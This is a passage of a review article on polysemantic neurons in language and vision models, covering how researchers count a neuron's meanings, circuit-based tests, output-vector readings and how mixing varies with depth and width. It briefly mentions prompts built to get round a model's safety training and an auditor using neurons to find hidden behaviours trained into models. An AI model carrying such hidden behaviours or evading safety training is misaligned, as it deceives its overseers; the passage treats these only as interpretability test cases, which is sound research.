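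*DUNE* groups a neuron's firings by their causes in the layer below, as Dreyer and colleagues' method does, so it doesn't need an outside embedding. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among subunits whose activations add up exactly to the neuron's own. In the image model DINOv2, it split unit 28 into two subunits and unit 286 into four. Both methods could split a neuron that has only one meaning, such as one of InceptionV1's dog-head detectors.

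The number of meanings found also depends on how many examples researchers examine. If 2% of a neuron's strong firings concern a second topic, a random sample of 25 strong firings has only about a 1% chance of including at least three on that topic, the minimum Geva and colleagues required for a pattern. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 20, although k-means might still merge them with a larger group.

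Even a modest change in the number of patches can have a large effect on how neurons rank. Gupta and Kumar ranked neurons by their index using the 40 strongest patches for each neuron, and again using the 50 strongest. The two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.42, even though each set of 50 includes the original 40.

Choosing more groups does not necessarily reveal more meanings. La Rosa and colleagues settled on five because adding more mostly repeated the same labels. Kopf and colleagues found that more groups improved a neuron's best description but made the average one worse, because the algorithm split coherent patterns. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues also criticise preset numbers of groups and choose the number automatically for each neuron. This removes one arbitrary choice, but researchers still have to decide whether two groups differ enough to count as separate meanings.

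A more useful count would merge groups that share an explanation and drop those whose explanations do not predict firing.

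## Does a neuron that fires on several things also do several jobs?

A neuron can respond to many kinds of text, but it has only one output vector. Each time it fires, it adds that vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Two unrelated texts that excite a neuron can therefore have the same effect on what the model writes next. Most earlier studies of polysemantic neurons looked at the texts that excite them. In 2026, several groups studied the neurons' effects, and the neurons seemed more orderly when judged that way.

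### Choosing neurons by their effect

To find the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of unfinished sentences. One pair was "The parents" and "The parent". They measured m, the difference between the model's scores for the right verb form ("are") and the wrong one ("is"), and estimated how much each neuron contributed to it:

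score = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation on the first sentence and a′ is its activation on the second. Suppose the activation is 4 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and each unit of activation raises m by 0.5. The neuron's score is then (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.5. A neuron with an activation of 6 on both sentences scores 0 because its activation doesn't change.

This estimate would be exact if m changed linearly with a, but a network contains many nonlinear operations. The usual remedy is to average the slope over several points between a′ and a, which is slow and can be imprecise. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, a method that runs the model normally on a sentence and then calculates slopes as if each nonlinear operation had multiplied its input by a fixed number. Where the model multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the slope for each. Without the halving,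 a gated neuron with factors of 4 and 3 would have its activation of 12 credited in full to both factors, and so counted twice.

They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, fixed all the others at their average activations, and calculated how much of the model's preference survived:

faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

In this formula, m_full comes from the intact model, m_kept from the model with only the chosen neurons working, and m_none from the model with every neuron fixed. If the values are 5, 4.8 and 1, the faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. The researchers also checked that fixing only the chosen neurons removed the preference.

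A circuit of roughly 100 of the model's nearly 459,000 neurons was enough to control the verb, and one of about 200 reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder entries were no smaller for the same accuracy. Some earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used the MLP layer's outputs, the numbers it adds to the residual stream, instead of the activations of the neurons inside it. Circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many units.

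The neurons in a small circuit may also have other jobs. If a model with 459,000 neurons had 10,000 skills and each skill used 200 neurons, the average neuron would be used in more than four skills.

A second task gives better evidence about individual jobs. The model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose existing descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

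One neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. By rescaling its activation alone, the researchers could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This effect fits the neuron's description, which says it fires on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The fit was looser for a neuron in the group that produces "Austin", which was described as firing on words ending in "un". That neuron may do something else on other text, or its description may be poor.

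### Neurons that work together on many subjects

Arora and colleagues chose their tasks in advance, so they could find only the jobs they had thought to look for. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched without a list of tasks in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran the same Llama model on 10 million prompts and recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer for each prompt. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups.

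One group of six neurons, spread across six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word beginning with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but with the group switched off it predicts "crucial". When Shilov and colleagues switched off all 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four others that matter on many kinds of prompt, most predictions barely changed.

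The article "an" can appear in texts about medicine, law or cooking, so someone who sorted this group's prompts by subject might call its neurons polysemantic, even though the group has only one effect.

The experiment also shows why switching off a single neuron can be misleading. Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect, because the others compensated. A researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that none of them had a function.

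However, this method is poorly suited to finding neurons with two jobs. Each time the algorithm divides the network, it assigns every neuron to only one group, although Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. The groups also account for only part of what the model does. On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group explained what the neurons in one or more layers contributed to the prediction, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The other prompts may depend on larger sets of neurons or on small groups that the search missed.

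### Sorting firings by their causes and effects

Tigges and colleagues tried to count the jobs of individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. To find which firings matter, they first switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert blocks, which raised its loss by 2.9%. According to inneratom-ai, who later ran a similar test on 23 models, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token. They switched off nothing in a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, so it was less sparse than it first appeared. Most activations still had little effect on the average prediction.

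For each neuron, Tigges and colleagues then traced the earlier neurons that drove its activation and the later neurons that used its output. They clustered these small circuits into modes, so firings with similar circuits belong to the same mode no matter how different the texts are.

Of the neurons studied, most had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes.

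Dreyer and colleagues grouped the firings of vision neurons only by their causes. This method could split a neuron that detects dog heads facing either way into two groups of firings, one for each direction. Tracing how the firings affect later neurons as well could show that both groups serve the same purpose.

But the number of modes still depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one. A neuron with different causes but the same effects could have one mode or two, depending on how much weight the clustering gives to causes and to effects.

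The Colorado neuron's rare "Tornado" mode could come from the letters the two words share or from the frequent tornadoes in parts of Colorado. The circuits could help decide which. Neurons that detect the letters would suggest that spelling explains the mode, and neurons that respond to the weather or the Great Plains that subject matter does.

If the neuron has the same sign in both modes, it adds the same vector to the residual stream after "Tornado" as after "Colorado". Any part of that vector that makes "Springs" more likely would improve the prediction after "Colorado" but worsen it after "Tornado", unless later neurons use the rest of the sentence to distinguish the two.

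How much a rare mode matters depends on the question. "Colorado" is a good summary of what the neuron usually does, but a researcher who relied on it to investigate a strange mistake about tornadoes would overlook the neuron. A mode that is rare in ordinary text also adds little to any total measured over that text, even if it has a large effect whenever it occurs.

Tigges and colleagues do not claim to have found a single meaning for every neuron, and accept that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

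### How well do descriptions predict firing?

In Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles passed a judgement about whether they had one main job. Tigges and colleagues instead tested whether descriptions of neurons make correct predictions. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers gave to a judge model:

| What the judge model did with the description | Result |
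|---|---|
| Predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulated strong activations token by token | Recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablation |
| Wrote text to excite the neuron | Stronger firing than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of existing text |

The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text. To recognise what activates the Colorado neuron, the judge only has to tell passages about Colorado from recipes, football reports and other unrelated passages. A description such as "the Rocky Mountains" might do nearly as well, because few random passages mention them either. Passages about Utah, passages about Denver that don't mention the state, and other words ending in "ado" would show more clearly whether the description was precise.

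A description can also do well on this test and still raise many false alarms in ordinary text. Suppose the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages that make a neuron fire and 95% of those that do not. If the neuron fires on 100 out of 100,000 passages, the judge identifies 95 of them but also wrongly picks 4,995 others, so about 2% of the passages it picks are correct.

A neuron can have more than one job even when a description of just one predicts its activity with high accuracy. If half the test passages activate a neuron and 2% of those involve its second meaning, a description that omits this meaning loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

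The second test is more demanding because the judge has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The researchers then replace the activations that ablation removed with these predictions and measure how far the model recovers. The 73% is a share of the recoverable damage. If ablation increased the loss by 10 units and at most 8 were recoverable, a score of 73% would mean that the model recovered about 5.8 units.

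This test covered only high activations. Tigges and colleagues report that the stronger a firing is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a neuron adds up ten clues worth one point each, only one combination of clues totals 10, but 252 combinations total 5. The strongest firings therefore have a lot in common, while moderate ones can occur for many reasons. The same would be true of a random direction, so this pattern is not evidence that neurons have especially clear meanings.

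The third result shows that a description can do more than summarise existing examples. The judge wrote new text, which probably would not have excited the neuron so strongly if the description had named something that merely accompanied the real cause. The result does not rule out other causes, because a judge given the description "Colorado" could write text about Colorado that strongly excites the neuron without ever discovering the Tornado mode.

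### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap focus mostly on what a neuron contributes to the output. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The context determines whether and how strongly the neuron fires, but the vector it adds is always the same.

That vector is a list of thousands of numbers, so they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate it into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced this method for reading the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains, it starts with a small nudge to the residual stream at some layer and records how the final layer moves in response. Averaging over many prompts and positions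 gives a table of numbers, J, that describes the typical effect of every possible nudge at that layer. Applied to a neuron, it gives:

token scores = W × J × w_out

W is the part of the model that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. A high score means adding w_out usually makes that token more likely.

The neuron that adds "John" for both the password-cracking tool and the Gospel author shows why the sign matters. Suppose the lens gives "John" a score of −0.6 for w_out. The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, and an activation of −5 adds −5 × −0.6 = 3 to the score for "John", even though the lens score alone would suggest that the neuron suppresses the name.

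Someone who read only the texts that activate this neuron might see a mix of computer security and Christianity, but the neuron's output vector shows what the two have in common.

Whether this is one job depends on why we are asking. "John" is enough to predict what the neuron will add. But someone who wants the model to forget a hacking tool also has to consider the Gospel, because switching off the neuron could affect both. Switching off this neuron alone probably would not remove either fact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent concepts related to the fact.

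The lens can also be wrong. It averages over contexts, so it may miss an effect that a neuron has only in unusual ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also found that measurements from some token positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version works mostly by discarding the groups of activations that produce poor readings, and it more reliably reveals the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

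Shone and Dunlap therefore supplemented the lens by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it more reasonable to interpret the neuron's vector in a single way.

### Two concepts at once, or at different times

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not mean that 99% of neurons have one job. The table shows what three invented neurons might add to the residual stream:

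| Neuron | On text about hacking | On text about the Bible | Two concepts at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared answer | "John" | "John" | No |
| Opposite poles | "password" | "prophet" | No |
| Mixed output | "password" and "prophet" | "password" and "prophet" | Yes |

The finding is evidence that neurons like the third are rare. Under superposition, one might expect a neuron shared by several features to have an output vector that points partly towards each of them, with other neurons cancelling the parts that don't fit the current input. If such vectors were common, and the lens could read both parts, Shone and Dunlap should have found many more cases with two concepts.

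But the second neuron has two unrelated jobs and never does both at once, because its activation cannot be positive and negative at the same time. This may be common, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that what excites one pole of a gated neuron barely predicts what excites the other.

A neuron can have different effects even with the same sign, because later neurons respond to everything in the residual stream, not just to what that neuron adds. For example, an output that makes numbers more likely could help finish a date in one sentence and a price in another, which some people would call one job and others two.

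How often two things appear together is also a poor guide to whether they share a neuron. If two independent topics each appear on 1% of tokens and a neuron fires on either one, both topics will be present in only 0.5% of its firings. If each topic appears on 5% of tokens, the figure is 2.6%. Superposition would also produce a low rate, since it works best for features that rarely appear together.

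The percentage is calculated over cases rather than neurons, so it could miss a minority of very mixed neurons that fire rarely. A more informative test would take all the strong firings of one neuron, separate them by sign, and check whether the model uses them for the same purpose. Tigges and colleagues did something closer to this when they sorted firings into modes.

### Prompts outside the test data

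A description may fit all the text researchers examined but fail on other text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a similar objection to Goodfire's work. Researchers study the inside of a model partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried, so a description that works only on familiar text is not enough.

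The post lists several kinds of prompt that ought to be tested:

- **New patterns**, such as observations from a randomly generated world whose rules the model has to work out from the prompt.
- **Gibberish**, made of random words or phrases.
- **Glitch tokens**, strings that make models behave strangely.
- **Special documents**, such as system prompts and the statements of principles that developers emphasise in later stages of training.
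- **Attacks**, such as prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

The 2.9% rise in loss does not resolve this objection, because it is an average. If the loss doubled on an unusual 0.1% of tokens that started with a typical loss, the average would rise by only about 0.1%. The text that agents wrote to excite neurons was new, but they wrote it to match descriptions they already had. Gibberish might excite the same neurons for reasons that no description mentions.

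Shilov and colleagues' prompts came mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, so the same objection applies to their groups. Good results on ordinary text are weak evidence about the prompts that matter most for safety, though this does not show that any of the descriptions are wrong.

Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. These results suggest that some neurons' meanings carry over to unusual cases like these. But the researchers selected neurons that looked useful for each task, so the results do not show how often a typical neuron's description would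 fail.

The post by testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt. The Texas neurons meet this standard because the question mentions Dallas but not Texas, and they reveal a step between the question and the answer. A neuron that fires on the word "Colorado" and is labelled "Colorado" is much less informative.

### Should one expect neurons to share jobs at all?

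These experiments don't rule out neurons with several jobs, but there may be theoretical reasons to expect few. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a typical transformer compresses features in its residual stream but not in its neurons. The argument is about well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features.

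Linsefors's first reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Features in the residual stream can have nearly perpendicular directions, but their small overlaps add up. In a stream of 2,560 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by about 2%. If 50 features are active at full strength, their overlaps with an absent feature partly cancel but still typically add up to about 14% of a full signal. A neuron can ignore this if it stays inactive until the signal is much stronger. If the neuron's own activation were also ambiguous between several features, the next layers would receive that ambiguity on top of the noise already in the stream.

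The second reason is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, about 348,000 neurons write to a stream of only 2,560 numbers. Linsefors also thinks a mechanism to correct the errors from superposition in neurons would probably use more resources than it saved.

The fourth reason is that VPD, a method from Goodfire for dividing a model's weights into parts, found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If neurons were storing many extra features, we might expect more parts than neurons. But the count would also be low if VPD missed some parts or merged them.

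Sharing a neuron among rare features may be efficient because they seldom occur together, and a separate neuron for each would be inactive most of the time. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how much it harms performance when the features do occur together, and on how many other neurons the model needs to tell them apart. Linsefors expects these drawbacks to outweigh the benefit, but presents this as a current belief rather than a proof.

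Even if this is right, neurons could still be polysemantic, because superposition and polysemanticity are different things, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Bricken and colleagues trained models in a way designed to rule out superposition, and the models' neurons still responded to several features.

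## In which layers are mixed neurons most common?

In language models, the best-documented mixed neurons are in early layers, while middle layers contain some neurons that seem to have a single meaning. In image classifiers, most measurements suggest that neurons become more mixed towards the end of the network. Some of this contrast may come from the measurements, because a neuron that responds to an abstract idea can look much like one that responds to several unrelated things.

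### Phrases in early layers, context in the middle

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing to look for features in seven Pythia models. When they probed for compound words such as "social security", they found mixed neurons in early layers. They then probed for features of a whole passage by averaging each neuron's activation over the passage and training classifiers to predict the passage's human language, its programming language, or which part of the training data it came from.

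This led them to context neurons, mostly in middle layers, that each seemed to have one meaning. One fires on French, one on code in the programming language Go, and one on US patent documents. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but the Go neuron fires on it only in Go code, so it may help the model interpret the keyword there. Ablating a context neuron made predictions worse in its own context and barely changed them elsewhere. In the smallest model, ablating a single French neuron increased the loss on French text by 8% on average, though the effect was much weaker in the largest model.

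Gurnee and colleagues do not consider this proof that the neurons are monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments. They suggest looking for rare second meanings by reading the examples that most strongly activate the French neuron in text collections that should contain hardly any French.

The researchers searched only for particular phrases and contexts, so we can't tell what share of each layer's neurons are mixed. A middle layer could contain a few dozen clean context neurons and thousands of mixed ones.

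### Why phrases might share neurons

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences. Only a small fraction are useful phrases, but the smallest Pythia model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000. Gurnee and colleagues think GPT-3 can probably recognise the names of more people than it has neurons (about 5 million), and most names are at least two tokens long. If early layers have to recognise this many sequences, they don't have enough neurons to use a separate one for each.

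That explains why phrases would have to share neurons, but not why sharing would work better for phrases than for contexts. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features A and B:

- **Alternating:** Only A is present, and the model has to avoid mistaking it for B.
- **Simultaneous:** Both are present, and the model has to avoid mistaking them for an unusually strong A.

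Alternating interference is easier to handle because an activation function can separate strong signals from weak ones. If features A and B are independent and each appears on one token in 1,000, then in a million tokens, exactly one of them is present on about 2,000 and both are present on about one. Two-token phrases never interfere simultaneously, because only one such phrase can end at a given token. Contexts can, because they can occur together, as in a patent written in French.

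Phrases are also either present or absent, and a neuron can detect "social security" from only the current token and the one before it. Recognising French may require adding up small clues from many words, which gives the model a degree of confidence rather than a clear yes or no. A weak signal for French would be easy to confuse with interference from another feature. Context also affects predictions on many tokens, so it may be worth dedicating a whole neuron to it.

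Later layers could still contain mixed neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. A passage is rarely both, so the model could use the context to determine which feature is present. Clean context neurons might therefore make it easier for other neurons to be mixed.

### A trace in the weights

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the weights of all the neurons in each layer, a method that does not require choosing features to look for. They expected neurons that recover closely packed features to have large input weights and strongly negative biases.

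A simplified example shows why. Suppose the residual stream stores n phrases in just two dimensions, as evenly spaced directions around a circle. A ReLU neuron should output 1 for its own phrase and 0 for the phrases on either side. If its weights have length r and point towards its own phrase, and its bias is b, then:

r + b = 1

r × cos(360°/n) + b = 0

The solution is r = 1 / (1 − cos(360°/n)) and b = 1 − r:

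| Phrases stored in two dimensions | Length of the weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| 16 | 13.1 | −12.1 |
| 32 | 52.0 | −51.0 |

As the circle gets more crowded, the neuron has to magnify the small differences between neighbours more, and its threshold has to be higher.

The researchers multiplied the length of each neuron's input weights by its bias for every neuron in the seven models. They found the expected pattern mainly in early layers, and concluded that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. The first layer is an exception to the argument, because in Pythia its neurons receive information only about the current token and cannot detect phrases.

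However, these weights are at most indirect evidence of mixed neurons. In the circle example, each neuron responds to exactly one phrase, even though the phrases are crowded together in its input. A strongly negative bias may also just mean that a neuron rarely fires. The evidence that early neurons respond to unrelated phrases comes from looking at the text that activates them.

### Scores that fall with depth

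Bills and colleagues found that explanation scores for neurons in GPT-2 XL fell with depth, according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*. This is the opposite of what one might expect if early layers are the most mixed, since their neurons should then be the hardest to describe. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) describes the same trend and gives an average score of 0.15 for the whole model.

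The fall may not be steady. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for layer 10, in the first quarter of the model's 48 layers. If the two averages use the same kind of score, layer 10 was already about average, whereas a steady fall would have left it clearly above average.

The fall in scores could mean that later neurons are more mixed, or only that their activity is harder to predict from a description. Gurnee and colleagues' early neuron, which responds to unrelated phrases, could score well if its description listed the most common ones. A later neuron with a single meaning could score badly if, for example, it fired when a writer was about to qualify a claim, because that meaning is easy to state but hard to use to predict the neuron's activity on each token.

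Atkinson and Feucht also describe SASC, a method by Singh, Hsu and colleagues that helps separate these possibilities. A language model summarises the short pieces of text that most activate a unit, then writes new text to fit the summary. The score is how much more the unit activates on this text than on unrelated text. Singh, Hsu and colleagues applied SASC to dictionary entries from BERT instead of neurons, and the scores still got worse in later layers.

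Dictionary learning is supposed to separate mixed meanings, so this suggests that later features are harder to describe even when mixing is not the main problem. But SASC uses short pieces of text, so it is worse at describing features that depend on longer context, which are probably more common in later layers. Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that responses in GPT-2 depend less on the exact word in later layers also fits this explanation.

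An experiment on layer 10 provides some evidence for mixing. Bills and colleagues started with random combinations of the layer's neurons. They had GPT-4 describe what activated each combination and predict its activations. They then adjusted the combination to fit the predictions better and repeated the process. The resulting combinations had an average score of 0.718, nearly five times the average for the layer's individual neurons.

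So layer 10 does contain features that GPT-4 can describe, even though it describes most of the neurons badly. However, the procedure searched for combinations that were easy to describe, so it may have missed everything abstract. Repeating it at many depths would be useful. If the neurons got harder to describe with depth but the best combinations stayed easy, that would point to mixing. If both got harder, abstraction would be the more likely reason.

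The trend might also look different if researchers described how neurons affect the output. Bills and colleagues' descriptions cover only the text that activates a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence and make most capitalised tokens more likely, an effect that a description of the punctuation alone would miss.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers of a current model. This should make it easier to compare neurons in early and late layers, because a researcher could translate the outputs of both into words and judge them in the same way.

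### Two stages of ResNet-50

Gupta and Kumar compared the Polysemanticity Index of neurons in the third and fourth stages of ResNet-50, a vision network. The index is high when the 50 image patches that most strongly activate a neuron form distinct groups that match image categories and written descriptions.

Neurons in the fourth stage had much higher scores. Their median was above the 75th percentile for the third stage, so more than half of them outscored three-quarters of the neurons in the earlier stage. Gupta and Kumar also measured how well the index and its components distinguished real neurons from randomized data. The table shows how often a random real neuron would outscore a random control:

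| Measure | Third stage | Fourth stage |
|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| Separation between groups | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Match with image categories | 89.0% | 93.4% |
| Match with descriptions | 82.0% | 87.4% |

One group of researchers concludes that polysemanticity emerges with depth as networks pack complex concepts into fewer neurons. But they compared only two of the network's four stages, and their examples suggest another explanation. The highest-scoring neurons in the third stage responded to textures and simple patterns, such as fur, stripes and latticework, while those in the fourth responded to objects and their parts, such as dog faces, car wheels and bird wings.

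Suppose a late neuron responds to musical instruments. Its patches might form one group of violins and another of drums, each matching an image category and a description, so the index would be high even though the neuron has one abstract meaning. An earlier neuron that responds to both fur and latticework is more mixed, but its index could be lower because these textures appear in pictures of many different things, so its groups would match the image categories less well.

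The patches also cover a larger part of the image in later stages, which gives CLIP, the model that compares them, more to recognise. This could make the groups look more distinct even if the neurons are no more mixed.

Nguyen and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in their copy of AlexNet. The neurons that seemed to mix different things, such as turtles and scuba divers, were also in the later layers.

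### People comparing neurons with dictionary entries

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, asked people to judge images instead of using written descriptions. Their three online experiments had 481 participants in total and tested units from ResNet50 and VGG16, an older image classifier. The units were either single neurons or dictionary entries obtained with methods such as sparse autoencoders.

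A unit counted as interpretable if people could reliably see a common visual pattern in the images that activated it most and recognise that pattern in new images. The second requirement helps rule out imagined patterns, which should be of little use for judging new images.

Dictionary entries were consistently more interpretable than neurons, and their advantage increased in deeper layers. This is better evidence of mixing than a fall in neuron scores alone, because if later features were just harder to interpret, dictionary entries from the same layers should have become harder to interpret too.

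Still, a growing advantage does not mean that neurons became less interpretable. The gap would grow from 5 to 15 percentage points if neurons fell from 80% to 70% while dictionary entries stayed at 85%, but also if neurons improved from 70% to 75% and dictionary entries from 75% to 90%.

Abstraction could also account for some of the gap. A dictionary might have one entry for violins and another for drums, and people would easily see what the pictures for each entry had in common. A musical-instrument neuron would seem less interpretable because its meaning is broader and its pictures would look more varied.

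Colin and colleagues also found that judging individual neurons can hide differences between networks. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16, but they saw this only when they compared dictionary entries. They suggest that ResNet50 spreads its features over more neurons, so looking at one neuron at a time understates how clear those features are. The same problem could affect a comparison between two layers of one network.

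### Why descriptions favour different layers

*CoSy* (2024) tested several methods of describing neurons in words on ResNet18, using 50 random neurons from each of the network's four main stages and 50 from its output layer. The descriptions' scores generally rose towards the output for every method on both measures, the opposite of the trend in GPT-2 XL. The paper suggests that simple visual features are hard to describe in words.

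One likely reason for the opposite trends is that language models are closest to everyday words in their early layers, while image classifiers are closest to them in their late layers. A language model starts with words, so an early neuron that responds to "return" is easy to describe. An image classifier starts with pixels and ends with named categories, so a late neuron that responds to dogs is easier to describe than an early one that responds to a particular arrangement of light and dark edges.

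A description score partly measures how close a neuron's features are to everyday language, so it is a poor guide to which layers are most mixed. The scores do not show that neurons have more unrelated meanings in the early layers of vision models such as ResNet18 or the late layers of language models such as GPT-2 XL.

Testing predictions about new inputs would help distinguish abstract neurons from mixed ones. If a neuron's strongest examples are violins and drums, a researcher could predict that it will also respond to harps. If they are violins and tractors, no obvious idea connects them, and a harp should activate the neuron only to the extent that it resembles a violin. Running this test on randomly chosen neurons from every layer would compare the layers better than a single score for how easy the neurons are to describe.

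### The last layer of InceptionV1

The strongest example of mixed neurons in late layers may have resulted mostly from how InceptionV1 was built. Leiphone reports an early estimate that about 5% of the neurons in its last layer were readable, while Cammarata reports 99% to 100% for his improved version of the same size.

Cammarata blames architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", and says weak interpretability tools made them look even worse. He used changes that researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* notes that InceptionV1 predates the adoption of batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, and Adam, a method for adjusting the weights. Both make deep networks much easier to train.

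The comparison between 5% and 99% overstates the effect of architecture, because the tools changed too. According to Leiphone, the original InceptionV1 also looks considerably more interpretable with the new tools. But better tools don't explain the whole difference, since Cammarata still finds messy deep layers when he retrains the original design. A fairer comparison would use the same tools on both versions and have people judge the neurons without knowing which version each came from.

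Leiphone reports a similar figure for ConvNeXt, a more modern image classifier, in which Cammarata's team found over 99% of last-layer neurons readable. So last-layer neurons aren't necessarily mixed. InceptionV1 also had some messy neurons in its first layer, and *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* suggests that the training signal may not have reached that layer well. Training problems can therefore affect either end of a network, and someone who studied only InceptionV1 could mistake their effects for a general effect of depth.

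This objection applies less to Colin and colleagues' result because it comes from two networks with different designs, ResNet50 and VGG16. Only ResNet50 has connections that let information bypass layers. But two image classifiers are a small sample, and the high readability of ConvNeXt's last layer is a reason to repeat the experiment on newer designs.

A depth trend can also come from the training set-up or an arbitrary cut-off. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) studied learned features, not neurons, in a small six-layer model of financial data. An earlier version reported a change from 251 polysemantic features in layer 1 to 66 monosemantic ones in layer 5. The trend disappeared once the researchers removed a data leak and an extra training signal, and the paper withdraws the original result.

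Under the new controls, almost no features were monosemantic in any layer. Average entropy, which measures how evenly a feature's responses are spread and ranges from 0 to 1, was between about 0.95 and 0.97 in every layer. The paper also attributes the original result partly to sorting features by a threshold. If the threshold were 0.50, for example, a drop in entropy from 0.51 to 0.49 would change a feature's label from "polysemantic" to "monosemantic".

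## Do wider and larger networks have fewer mixed neurons?

If features share neurons because neurons are scarce, a network with more neurons should have fewer mixed ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave this as one reason to expect larger image models to be easier to interpret. But a larger network may also learn more features, and if the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons, sharing could increase.

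### How a network divides limited room

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) worked out this trade-off for simple networks in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They gave each feature i a capacity, the fraction of a dimension that the network devotes to it:

C_i = (w_i·w_i)² / [(w_i·w_1)² + (w_i·w_2)² + … + (w_i·w_N)²]

Here w_i lists the weights from feature i to each neuron, and N is the number of features. If w_i is orthogonal to every other feature's weights, the capacity is 1. Suppose two neurons represent three features whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. The dot product of w_i with itself is 1 and with each of the others is −0.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3.

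The three capacities add up to 2, the number of neurons. The total can never exceed the number of neurons, D, so if all N features matter equally, each gets at most D/N. In a network with 100 neurons and 300 features, each feature gets at most a third of a dimension. In one with 1,000 neurons and 5,000 features, each gets at most a fifth, so there is more sharing even though the network has ten times as many neurons.

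When features differ in importance, the network gives capacity to whichever feature would reduce the loss most. For a network whose neurons square their inputs, Scherlis and colleagues derived the best allocation exactly:

C_i = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3), limited to between 0 and 1

The importance of feature i is v_i, and λ is the value that makes the capacities add up to D. The kurtosis, k, is higher for rarer features. For example, k is 11 for a feature that is present one time in eleven, always at the same strength and positive as often as negative. The formula applies when k is above 3; otherwise, each feature gets either a full dimension or nothing.

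The table applies the formula to 14 invented features with a kurtosis of 11. One has an importance of 8, three have an importance of 2, and ten have an importance of 0.2.

| Neurons | Capacity of the main feature | Capacity of each middling feature | Capacity of each minor feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/10 |

With two or three neurons, the features of middling importance have to share neurons. A fourth neuron ends the sharing, but a fifth brings it back, because the network can then represent minor features that it previously left out. So even in this simple model, adding neurons doesn't steadily reduce sharing.

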